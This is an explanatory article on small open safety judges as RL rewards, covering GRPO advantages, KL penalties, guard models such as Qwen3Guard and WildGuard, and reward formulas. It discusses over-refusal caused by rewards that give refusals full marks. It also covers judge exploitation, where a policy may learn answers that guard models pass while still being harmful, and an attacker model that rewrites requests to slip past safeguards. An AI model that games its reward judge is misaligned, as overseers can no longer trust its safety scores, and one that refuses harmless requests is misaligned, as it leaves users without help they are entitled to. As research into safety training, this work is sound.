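# Small open models as safety judges in reinforcement learning

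## What does a small safety judge do in a reinforcement learning loop?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a grader outside the model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In mathematics or programming, the grader can be an ordinary program that compares the final answer with a key or runs the code. There is no such program for safety, because it takes judgment to decide, for example, whether a reply about medication doses helps a worried parent or someone planning self-harm. A training run needs tens of thousands of these judgments, so developers often use a second language model as the grader.

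Researchers call the model in training the policy, a term that here has nothing to do with rules about allowed content. A second model, the judge, reads a prompt and a response and returns a verdict or a score, which becomes the reward. A small judge has roughly 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and many small judges are open, meaning anyone can download the weights and run them. Training pushes the policy towards whatever the judge scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake. The policy's scores can therefore rise while its answers get no better, a problem called judge exploitation. Most controlled experiments on this problem come from mathematics and general chat, and only a few train against a small open safety judge.

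### One training step

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) ran a set of small safety-training experiments. Their main policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. Most runs took their reward from Jev, a closed commercial judge that customers use over the internet. Two runs instead used WildGuard, an open judge with 7 billion parameters, and this section focuses on those.

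At the start of each step, the training software draws 32 prompts from a pool of 12,000. The pool is 40% harmful requests, 30% borderline requests, and 30% ordinary instructions. The policy generates eight responses to each prompt, sampled with enough randomness that they usually differ. Each response is a rollout, so one step produces 256 rollouts.

Every rollout then goes to WildGuard together with its prompt. WildGuard outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the response is harmful and for whether it refuses the request, and the software compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for each. The reward is based on the harm probabilities for harmful prompts and on the refusal probabilities for harmless ones, since refusing a harmless request is also a failure. WildGuard has no reference answers, and it is called a frozen judge because its weights don't change during training.

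An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) converts the eight rewards for each prompt into eight advantages, and the optimizer uses them to adjust the policy's weights slightly. Lee and colleagues adjusted only an adapter, a small set of added weights. The updated policy then answers the next 32 prompts. The run ends after 300 steps, which take about six hours on a single high-end GPU.

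### How GRPO turns verdicts into advantages

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project on mathematical reasoning. The older standard method, PPO, trains an extra model about as large as the policy just to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO drops the extra model and compares the responses to one prompt with each other. If response i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

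and every token in response i gets that same number. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely, a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose a judge scores eight responses to a harmful prompt, giving 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and two of them pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. For 0/1 rewards with k passes in a group of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G−k))/G, which here is √12/8, or about 0.433. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) centres its analysis on this form of the standard deviation. Each passing response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages in a group always sum to zero.

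| Passes out of eight | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | none in the group |

The rarer a verdict is within its group, the harder it pushes on the response that received it, even when the verdict is wrong. Suppose the policy complies with a dangerous request all eight times and the judge wrongly passes one of the eight. That response gets +2.65, the largest advantage a group of eight can produce and the same advantage a lone correct refusal would get. The size of the whole update partly offsets this. Bay and Yearick prove that for 0/1 rewards the update equals the standard deviation times the average difference in direction between passing and failing responses, so a lopsided group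 has a smaller multiplier than an evenly split one. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips dividing by the standard deviation, so the lone pass gets +0.875.

In the top and bottom rows of the table, all eight rewards are equal, so each reward minus the mean is zero, and so is every advantage. (The standard deviation is also zero, so software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The policy learns nothing about safety from such a group. If each response passes with probability p, all eight get the same verdict with probability p⁸ + (1−p)⁸. This is 10% when p is 0.25 but 66% when p is 0.95, so a prompt provides a safety signal less often as the policy becomes more consistent on it.

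GRPO gets no signal from a group of responses that all receive the same reward, and such groups can be common when the safety reward is 0/1. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained reasoning models on harmful prompts with a 0/1 safety reward and found that half of the eight-response groups were entirely unsafe. In the two runs where Lee and colleagues turned Jev's output into a 0/1 reward, 92% of the groups on harmful prompts carried no signal. Most of those groups were presumably unanimous passes, because a reference judge used only for measurement labelled fewer than a fifth of the responses harmful. GRPO gives every response in a unanimous group an advantage of zero, whether the policy has little left to learn on the prompt or much. A common remedy, which *DAPO* (2025) introduced for reasoning tasks, is to discard unanimous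 groups and keep sampling until the batch holds only mixed ones. This avoids wasted updates, but the policy never learns from the prompts on which it always fails.

### The KL penalty

The advantage is the part of the objective that depends on the judge. The objective also subtracts a KL penalty, which is the KL divergence times a coefficient β. KL divergence measures how far the policy's token probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, usually the model as it was before training. *DeepSeekMath* describes the penalty as the standard protection against over-optimizing a reward model. Keeping the policy close to the reference copy limits how far it can exploit the judge's errors.

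Papers differ on how heavily to weight the KL penalty, a weight usually written as β. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. Lee and colleagues used 0.001 in their main safety runs, where the typical per-token divergence ended at 0.27 to 0.40. It ended at 0.06 in two runs with β at 0.01, but those runs also halved the learning rate, so the larger penalty may not explain the whole difference. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies for general chat with no penalty because they had seen no benefit from one. Chen and colleagues added an extra penalty on benign prompts only, reasoning that a policy should keep its old behaviour on ordinary requests and be free to change on harmful ones.

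When all the advantages in a group are zero, the penalty still pulls the policy back towards the starting model. In some set-ups an entropy bonus, which favours varied output, also remains active. Chen and colleagues prove that if every response within reach is unsafe, these two terms together spread the policy over the unsafe responses more evenly than before. In their training runs, too, unsafe responses to hard prompts persisted and grew more diverse.

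### Four kinds of judge

The loop needs a number for each rollout and works the same way wherever the number comes from. Developers get it from four kinds of model.

A trained reward model is a language model that has been retrained, typically on pairs of responses with the better one labeled, to output a score instead of text. It gives no reasons and no category of harm. Chen and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter reward model ArmoRM to produce three continuous scores, for safety, utility and honesty.

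Guard models return labels. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta built the best-known early one by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. It takes a conversation and a numbered list of forbidden categories, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". If the output is "unsafe", a second line gives the codes of the violated categories. Since the first word is a single token, its probability can also serve as a graded score. WildGuard, which *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, describes as a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, also labels refusals. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team (2025), comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It chooses between safe, controversial and unsafe, names the category, and adds a line on whether the response refuses.

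A general chat model can serve as the judge without special training if the prompt tells it what to look for and how to answer. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did this in 300-step GRPO runs, standing in for user feedback. *RAPO* (2026), a method for safe reasoning, needs no second model because the policy's own starting version supplies the rewards, using a grading prompt. Prompted judges of this size used to be barely usable. When *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tried the open Vicuna-13B on chat answers, its error rate ranged from 22.5% to 78.8% depending on the prompt, largely because it ignored the required answer format. That formatting problem has since gone away. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) asked small models for a one-word verdict on whether an answer to a mathematics,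 science or general question was correct. Every model run this way with at least 1.5 billion parameters gave a readable verdict more than 99.9% of the time, though the verdict wasn't always right.

The fourth kind is the reasoning judge, which writes out its thinking before the verdict. Liu and colleagues built their judges from Qwen3 models. These judges rate a chat response from 0 to 9, some after reasoning and some without it. To get a finer reward than a whole number, the software multiplies each possible score by the probability the judge gives it and adds the results.

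These kinds of judge overlap. *RSafe* (2025) is a guard model that reasons before it labels, and some chat models can run with reasoning on or off, so the same weights can serve as either kind of judge.

### Why developers choose small open models

A training run of 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, produces 76,800 rollouts, each of which needs at least one verdict from the judge. Laddha and colleagues calculate the cost of a paid judge by multiplying the number of verdicts by the price of the tokens read and written for each one. They test judges with limits of 10 and 8,192 tokens per verdict. With one verdict per rollout, the judge would write at most 768,000 tokens over the run at the lower limit and about 629 million at the higher one.

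The cost of running a judge depends at least as much on how much it writes as on its size. The rewards in *RAPO* come from quick forward passes that use negligible compute compared with the weight updates. Liu and colleagues gave their reasoning judges four machines with eight GPUs each, as many as they used to train the policy, and the runs took around 120 hours. Closed judges can also be cheap. Lee and colleagues paid between 1.60 and 2.20 dollars per run for Jev, which returns a probability and no text. When a commercial judge is that cheap, price is a weak reason to choose an open one.

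The stronger argument for an open judge is that it stays the same. *ExpertLongBench* (2025), a benchmark of expert writing tasks, lists three concerns about closed judges: cost, data privacy and unannounced version changes. The version of Jev changed between Lee and colleagues' Llama experiments and their later Qwen experiments. The two versions agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of test items, but the researchers had to rescore more than 4,000 items to find that out. Even within one version, a closed judge may score the same item differently from one run to the next. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), open judges of 3 to 14 billion parameters ran deterministically on local hardware, while the OpenAI models they were compared with did not offer fully deterministic output.

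Small open judges also offer privacy and control of the weights. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a judge of psychological safety in chatbot conversations, runs entirely on a local machine, so sensitive transcripts never leave it and nobody has to scrub them first. It has 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion active for any one token, which is above the usual range for small judges. A developer who holds the weights can inspect them, read token probabilities and fine-tune the judge to different content rules. Inan and colleagues released Llama Guard's weights partly because the moderation services available at the time enforced fixed rules and allowed no fine-tuning.

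The drawback of a frozen judge is that its errors stay the same, and the policy has 300 steps in which to encounter them. *DeepSeekMath* describes an alternative in which the reward model keeps training on the policy's newest outputs, mixed with 10% of older data, but this gives up the stability of a frozen judge.

### From human labels to guard models

Before models served as judges, reinforcement learning from human feedback relied on people to compare pairs of responses. A preference model learns to predict their choices, and its score serves as the reward. This typically takes tens of thousands of human labels, and the reward reflects the labellers' preferences, including unhelpful ones. At the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused controversial questions. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and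 colleagues (2022) replaced the human labels for harm with a language model's judgments. They wrote about ten principles, had the model use a principle to pick the better of two responses, and trained a preference model on those picks to provide the reward. They kept human labels only for helpfulness. Their models were large and closed, with up to 52 billion parameters, and larger models were better at spotting harm. Bai and colleagues also made AI supervision conditional on the supervisor's capability being able to grow in proportion to that of the model it supervises. A small, frozen judge supervising a stronger policy does not obviously meet that condition.

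AI feedback then spread in simpler forms that put the judge's score directly into the reward, without a preference model in between. Guard models, however, originated in content filtering. Inan and colleagues designed Llama Guard in late 2023 to filter the inputs and outputs of chat products, and they chose the smallest of the three Llama 2 sizes mainly to keep running costs low. WildGuard followed in 2024 and Qwen3Guard in 2025, and Qwen presented its guard model as a training reward as well as a filter. Providing a reward is harder than filtering in one respect, because the policy is trained to raise the guard model's score, while most text that reaches a filter hasn't been tuned against it.

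### False passes and false alarms

A judge can make two kinds of errors. In a false pass, it rewards a bad response, such as a harmful one it labels safe or a wrong answer it accepts as right. In a false alarm, it penalizes a response that was fine.

In GRPO, a judge's false passes and false alarms affect the policy differently. If one of the two passes in the earlier group is false, the harmful response gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the real refusal. The error also lowers the refusal's advantage, which would have been +2.65 if it were the only pass. A false alarm gives a good answer to a harmless question a negative advantage. If the judge makes this error on a whole class of questions, the policy learns to stop answering them, which is one cause of over-refusal, the habit of declining harmless requests. Either error does damage only when the judge passes some responses in the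 group and fails others. If it wrongly passes all eight, the policy learns nothing new from them, but the harmful behaviour remains.

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are ambiguous for these errors because papers differ in what they count as positive. Work on answer checking usually treats "correct" as the positive class, so a wrong answer that the judge accepts is a false positive. Work on harm detection usually treats "harmful" as positive, as Inan and colleagues do, so the same kind of error, accepting a harmful response, is a false negative. The Qwen3Guard report also covers harm detection, but it calls its safe training examples positive and its unsafe ones negative. A low false-positive rate can therefore mean either that a judge accepts few harmful responses or only that it rejects few harmless ones.

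## How is a safety verdict turned into a reward?

The developer decides how much reward each of a guard model's labels earns, and that decision can greatly change how the trained model behaves. Qwen's researchers trained the same starting model with the same guard model but different reward formulas. The resulting model refused about 97% of test prompts under one formula and about 5% under another.

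### One point for "safe"

The simplest formula gives a response 1 point if the judge labels it safe and 0 otherwise. A refusal contains nothing harmful, so it gets the same point as a safe and useful answer. With a perfect judge, a policy that refuses every prompt therefore scores as high as an ideal one.

If the judge makes no mistakes, a safe answer and a refusal both earn a reward of 1, but any false alarms on safe answers lower the average reward for answering. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe, substantive answers and never flags a refusal. Answering then earns 0.95 on average and refusing earns 1, so the best strategy is to refuse everything. Replacing the 0/1 label with the judge's probability of "safe" doesn't help, because a flat refusal usually gets the highest probability.

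A model can learn to refuse harmless prompts even if training doesn't include any. On a harmful prompt, the passing responses are mostly refusals, so GRPO makes refusals more likely. On an ordinary harmless prompt, every response passes, including refusals, so the group gives no signal in either direction. The habit of refusing can then spread from harmful prompts to harmless ones. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) shows through a gradient analysis that an update that teaches refusal on a harmful prompt also raises the preference for refusal on similar harmless prompts. The reward formula is therefore not the only cause of over-refusal, but a formula that gives refusals full marks does nothing to counter this spread.

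### Qwen's two formulas

In October 2025, Qwen published the most direct test of a small open guard model as a training reward. Qwen trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter policy model that can answer with or without a written thinking stage, and used the equally large Qwen3Guard-4B-Gen as the judge. It used the GSPO algorithm, which computes advantages within a group as GRPO does but weights each response as a whole instead of token by token.

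Qwen's researchers took their prompts from the harmful part of WildJailbreak, a public collection that includes plain harmful requests and disguised ones, known as jailbreaks. They had the untrained policy answer each prompt eight times and discarded the prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. This left 13,700 training samples for thinking mode and 6,700 for non-thinking mode.

The guard-only reward is 1 if Qwen3Guard labels both the thinking and the final answer "safe", and 0 otherwise. The middle label, "controversial", counts as a failure.

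The hybrid reward adds a second model, WorldPM-Helpsteer2, which scores how helpful a response is. If H is that score, the reward is

- min(−10, H) if the thinking or the answer is unsafe;
- min(−5, H) if the answer is a refusal;
- H in all other cases.

Each minimum works as a ceiling. An unsafe response can't score above −10 however helpful it is, and a refusal can't score above −5.

### A worked example

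Suppose one user asks how to poison a neighbour's barking dog, and another asks which foods are poisonous to dogs. The table gives three possible responses to each, with invented helpfulness scores.

| Prompt | Response | H | Guard-only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: poisoning the dog | Refusal | −1 | 1 | −5 |
| | Advice on dealing with the barking | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| | Instructions for poisoning | 4 | 0 | −10 |
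| Harmless: foods dogs can't eat | Refusal | −3 | 1 | −5 |
| | A list, with advice to call a vet | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| | A list, with tips for hiding the food in treats | 1 | 0 | −10 |

The guard-only reward gives the refusal and the useful answer the same score on both prompts. The hybrid reward ranks the useful answer first, the refusal second and the harmful answer last on both prompts, because the formula does not depend on whether the request was harmful. Even on the would-be poisoner's request, the policy receives a higher reward for redirecting than for refusing outright.

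This order depends on the scale of H. A safe but very poor answer with an H of −7 would score below a refusal at −5. All refusals with an H above −5 receive −5, so the policy earns no extra reward for refusing kindly or explaining why.

Whether training makes refusals more likely also depends on the other responses in the group. In a group of six refusals and two harmful answers, the hybrid reward gives each refusal an advantage of +0.58, so training makes refusing more likely. If the other two responses are safe and useful, each refusal gets −0.58 and each useful answer gets +1.73. The policy therefore learns to refuse first, and moves beyond refusing only if it sometimes samples a safe answer that is more helpful. Otherwise, the hybrid reward also trains it to refuse.

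### What the two policies did

Qwen tested the policies on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak's evaluation set. Qwen3-235B, a much larger chat model, and WildGuard both rated safety, and WildGuard also counted refusals. The last four columns measure general ability: chat quality (Arena-Hard-v2, with GPT-4.1 as judge), competition mathematics (AIME25), programming (LiveCodeBench) and graduate-level science (GPQA). All figures are percentages.

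| Mode and reward | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Safe, by WildGuard | Refusals | Arena-Hard | AIME25 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking, before training | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| Non-thinking, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Non-thinking, hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Thinking, before training | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
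| Thinking, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Thinking, hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

The guard-only policies became almost perfectly safe by refusing nearly everything in the test set. But their mathematics scores rose slightly and their chat win rates fell by only one or two points, so the refusals must have been concentrated on prompts that resembled the training data.

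The hybrid policies were much safer than the untrained model, even though they refused slightly less often. They also improved at chat, as expected, since their reward includes a helpfulness score. Results on the other tests are less clear. In thinking mode, the hybrid policy lost 4.7 points on GPQA, more than the guard-only policy did, but Qwen gives no error bars, so it is unclear whether the drop is noise.

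The refusal column doesn't measure over-refusal, because about nine in ten of the test prompts are harmful and refusing those is often right. But if the 96.6% covers all 2,210 prompts, the policy refused about 2,135 of them, including at least 135 harmless ones, or 64% of all the harmless prompts. The same calculation doesn't help with the hybrid policy. Its 5.3% comes to about 117 refusals, which could include more than half of the harmless prompts or none of them.

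### What the evaluation leaves unproved

Qwen kept Qwen3Guard out of the safety evaluation so that policies that had learned to exploit it would not get inflated scores. The two judges used instead, WildGuard and Qwen3-235B, are only partly independent of it. WildGuard is another small guard model and may share some of Qwen3Guard's blind spots. Qwen3-235B belongs to the same model family as Qwen3Guard, and an earlier version of it helped label Qwen3Guard's training data. Qwen's report gives no human ratings of the trained policies' answers.

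The two evaluators also give different estimates of how much harm remains. In non-thinking mode, before training, Qwen3-235B rated 52.5% of responses unsafe and WildGuard 35.3%, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. After hybrid training, the figures were 13.5% and 1.9%, or about 7 to 1. Thinking mode shows the same pattern. Harm fell by both measures, but it fell proportionally much further by WildGuard's, and WildGuard is the evaluator that more closely resembles the training judge.

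One explanation is that the policy learned to write answers that guard models pass even when the answers contain something harmful. Another is that training removed the obvious cases and left borderline ones, on which a strict and a lenient evaluator would differ. The published figures can't distinguish between these explanations. They do show that a guard model's label, combined with a helpfulness score, can make a 4-billion-parameter policy safer without making it refuse more, though how safe it became is much less certain.

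### Rewarding the right kind of refusal

Qwen's hybrid formula penalizes every refusal, even when refusing is the right response. An earlier OpenAI design, described in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), sorted prompts into three groups and specified the right response for each. Some prompts call for a brief, firm refusal. Others, such as a request for self-harm methods, call for a sympathetic refusal, and the rest call for an ordinary helpful answer.

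The judge, which they call a grader, never rates a response as a whole. It answers narrow yes/no questions about it, such as whether it contains an apology, whether it criticizes the user and whether it provides what the user asked for. The probabilities of "yes" become numbers φ₁, φ₂ and so on, and the total reward is

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights w on artificial examples: for each prompt they generated an ideal response, some flawed ones and an unacceptable one, and they adjusted the weights until the total reward put them in the right order. There are only about 20 weights for each type of response, so the fitting takes minutes on a laptop. The design needed 518 human-labelled responses, which served to tune the yes/no questions.

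Human raters then compared three policies. The one trained only for helpfulness avoided unsafe content 93.6% of the time and answered 98.1% of the prompts it should have answered. Adding human safety preferences raised the rate of avoiding unsafe content to 100% but cut the rate of answering to 84.7%. The policy trained with the rule-based reward avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and answered 97.0% of the prompts it should have. The policies and the grader were all large, closed models, and the grader was about the size of GPT-4.

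The first version of the human-preference policy refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set. Mu and colleagues traced this to their comparison data, which had too few examples of a refusal ranked low on a harmless prompt. As a result, the reward model learned to score needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set, but the imbalance within it was enough to cause this failure. Mu and colleagues then added the missing examples and trained a second version, which produced the figures above.

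Mu and colleagues also varied the size of the grader. Accuracy on the yes/no questions was 44%, 68%, 75% and 94% for the four graders, from smallest to largest. When they trained a mid-sized policy against each one, its safety stayed roughly constant, but over-refusal fell as the grader grew. With small graders, training mainly encouraged refusal. Small models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The over-refusal finding is still informative, because an evaluation that measured only safety would have missed the problem.

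### Safety as a limit

In a sum like OpenAI's, extra safety can always make up for lost helpfulness at a fixed rate. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) instead treated safety as a constraint. They asked crowdworkers to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the first set of rankings to score helpfulness and a cost model on the second to score harm. A cost score of zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe.

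Training maximizes the average reward J_R on condition that J_C, the average cost plus a safety margin, stays at or below zero. The algorithm turns this into a single quantity for the policy to minimize,

−J_R + λ · J_C

and adjusts the weight λ as it goes. While J_C is above zero, λ rises and harm counts for more. Once J_C drops below zero, λ falls and helpfulness takes over. The guard-only reward has no such relief: it pays as much for removing the last 1% of unsafe responses as for removing the first, even if the cheapest way to do it is to refuse more.

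Dai and colleagues compared this moving weight with seven fixed ones, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the moving weight, in comparisons judged by GPT-4. Over three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human ratings of helpfulness rose. The researchers also added new attack prompts between rounds, so these gains were not due to the formula alone.

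One of their side experiments suggests a risk in using a guard model this way. When they replaced the cost model with the raw scores of a plain safety classifier, harmlessness improved far less. Their cost model had learned from rankings as well as labels, so it could identify which of two unsafe responses was worse. A guard model trained only on labels has not been directly trained to make that comparison.

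The limit also applies only to the average, so many very safe responses can offset a few dangerous ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists two later methods that tighten it. HC-RLHF requires the limit to hold with high statistical confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

### Different questions for different prompts

If the developer knows in advance which training prompts are harmful, the reward can differ between harmful and harmless prompts, as it did in Lee and colleagues' WildGuard runs. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) scored responses to harmful prompts for safety and responses to harmless prompts for helpfulness, and mixed the two kinds of prompt to stop the policy collapsing into refusals. The policy was small, at 1.5 billion parameters, but the safety score came from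 OpenAI's moderation service and half of the helpfulness score came from GPT-5-mini, both of which are closed.

A small open judge fills both roles in the work of Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*. They train two models against each other. An attacker rewrites harmful requests to get past the defender's safeguards and rewrites harmless ones to look suspicious, and the defender learns to handle both. Qwen3Guard provides the defender's reward, which has two parts:

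- a harm term, positive for a safe response and negative for an unsafe or controversial one;
- a refusal term, positive for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and negative for the reverse.

If each term is worth 1 point, the refusal to help poison the dog earns +2, the advice about barking earns 0 and the poisoning instructions earn −2. Qwen's hybrid reward scores the advice higher than the refusal, so the two formulas train different behaviour on harmful prompts even though both use Qwen3Guard.

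If the formula is taken literally, refusing the harmless question about dog food scores 0, the same as the harmful answer, because the response loses a point for refusing but gains one for being safe. Yu and colleagues deal with this by instructing Qwen3Guard to judge how helpful a response is, instead of how harmful, when the prompt is harmless. A needless refusal then earns no credit for safety.

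The change has two drawbacks. Qwen trained the guard model to label safety and refusals, so how well the model rates helpfulness is uncertain. Also, because the judge no longer checks responses to harmless prompts for harm, it can penalize the tips for hiding poisonous food only if it rates them unhelpful.

The defenders mostly kept answering harmless questions. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the defender built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered 94.0% both before and after training. As judged by GPT-4o, which played no part in training, its rate was also unchanged, at 90.4%. The rate for the defender built on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 90.8% to 89.4%, as judged by Qwen3Guard.

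The safety figures depended far more on the judge. Qwen3Guard found that 6.8% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts succeeded against the Qwen2.5 defender, while WildGuard and GPT-4o each put the figure at 25.7%. All three judges had put it at 66% to 86% for the untrained model, so the improvement was real, but only Qwen3Guard, which had supplied the reward, put the trained model's rate as low as 6.8%.

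Yu and colleagues also repeated the training with WildGuard supplying the reward and everything else unchanged. The new defender answered 95.2% of the harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks, compared with 99.4% for the original. The researchers attribute the difference to the two guard models having slightly different boundaries between harmless and harmful, though the comparison is based on a single run.

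## How well do small safety judges agree with people and with each other?

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, the two guard models that Yu and colleagues tried as rewards, seem to draw the line between harmless and harmful in slightly different places. People also differ on where to draw it. A judge's benchmark score therefore reflects both its mistakes and how closely its content rules match those of the people who labelled the benchmark. The best small guard models agree well with human labels on standard tests, but much less well on responses from jailbreak attacks.

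### Measures of agreement

Suppose people label 100 responses and find 20 harmful. A judge flags 25, including 15 of those 20, so it makes 10 false alarms and 5 false passes.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | (15 + 70)/100 = 85% |
| Precision | Share of flagged responses that are harmful | 15/25 = 60% |
| Recall | Share of harmful responses that the judge flags | 15/20 = 75% |
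| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.67 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond what chance would produce | 0.57 |
| AUC | Probability that a random harmful response gets a higher harm score than a random harmless one | An AUC of 0.9 means the harmful one scores higher in nine pairs out of ten |
| Calibration | Match between the judge's probabilities and actual frequencies | Of responses rated 80% likely to be harmful, about 80% are |

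Papers often multiply F1 by 100, so 0.67 becomes 67.

Kappa takes the most explaining. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement two raters would reach if they gave out their labels independently. In the example, people call 20% of responses harmful and the judge calls 25% harmful. By chance they would both say "harmful" 5% of the time and both say "harmless" 60% of the time, so p_e is 0.65 and kappa is (0.85 − 0.65)/0.35 = 0.57. A judge that called every response safe would have an accuracy of 80% and a kappa of zero. On the usual scale, which *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reproduces, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect.

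AUC and calibration matter when the reward is the judge's probability instead of its label. A benchmark's AUC is an imperfect guide for GRPO because it compares responses to different prompts, while GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt, which may be much harder to tell apart. Calibration matters less if the harm probability is the whole reward, because GRPO's advantage formula cancels any uniform scaling of the scores. Calibration matters more when the developer adds the probability to a helpfulness score or turns it into a label at a fixed cut-off.

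### Why a good judge can penalise more harmless responses than harmful ones

Take 10,000 responses, of which 200 are harmful, and a judge that misses 11% of the harm and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (200) | 178 | 22 |
| Harmless (9,800) | 196 | 9,604 |

The judge is right 97.8% of the time, but more than half of the responses it penalizes are harmless. Its precision is 48%, its F1 is 0.62 and its kappa is 0.61. With the same error rates on a benchmark where half the responses are harmful, it would have a precision of 98% and an F1 of 0.93.

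F1 scores from two benchmarks are therefore hard to compare unless the share of harmful responses is similar. That share also changes during training. If the policy improves until only 20 responses in 10,000 are harmful, the judge catches about 18 of them and wrongly penalises about 200 others, so more than nine penalties in ten are mistakes. GRPO gives these mistakes a lot of weight, since the only failing response in a group of eight gets an advantage of −2.65. Random false alarms should largely average out over many updates, but false alarms that cluster on one topic won't average out.

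### Scores on public benchmarks

The most convenient comparison of guard models comes from Qwen, which tested its own three models and seven others on seven sets of English responses. The table's average covers all seven sets. Two of them, SafeRLHF and XSTest, show how much the results vary.

| Guard model | Average F1 | SafeRLHF | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 83.9 | 70.5 | 93.7 |
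| Qwen3Guard 4B | 83.7 | 69.8 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 82.0 | 66.6 | 91.3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 79.9 | 64.2 | 94.7 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 78.1 | 57.6 | 86.2 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 74.0 | 63.3 | 63.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 70.7 | 45.2 | 89.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 67.5 | 42.5 | 88.9 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 65.9 | 52.6 | 83.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 62.2 | 44.2 | 86.3 |

Qwen's researchers gave their own models an advantage in how they averaged scores. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The researchers reported both modes for each benchmark but used the better score in the average, while the other guard models had only one mode. This made little difference on the benchmarks for classifying responses, where the 4B and 8B models would each average 83.6 in strict mode alone. It mattered more on the benchmarks for classifying prompts, where strict mode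 alone would lower the 4B model's average from the reported 89.3 to about 86, slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0.

One of the seven response sets is also Qwen's own. It contains the written reasoning of thinking models, which Qwen's staff labelled by hand, and WildGuard does badly on it. Without that set, WildGuard and the smallest Qwen3Guard nearly tie, with averages of 81.4 and 81.8.

Model size explains very little of the variation in this table's scores. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard beats ShieldGemma 27B, a model 45 times larger, by 16 points. Within the Qwen3Guard family, going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters adds about two points, and nearly all of that gain is reached by 4 billion. Llama Guard 4 is larger and newer than Llama Guard 3 but scores lower. For a developer choosing a frozen judge, a guard model's training data seems to matter more than its size, at least for agreement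 with these labels.

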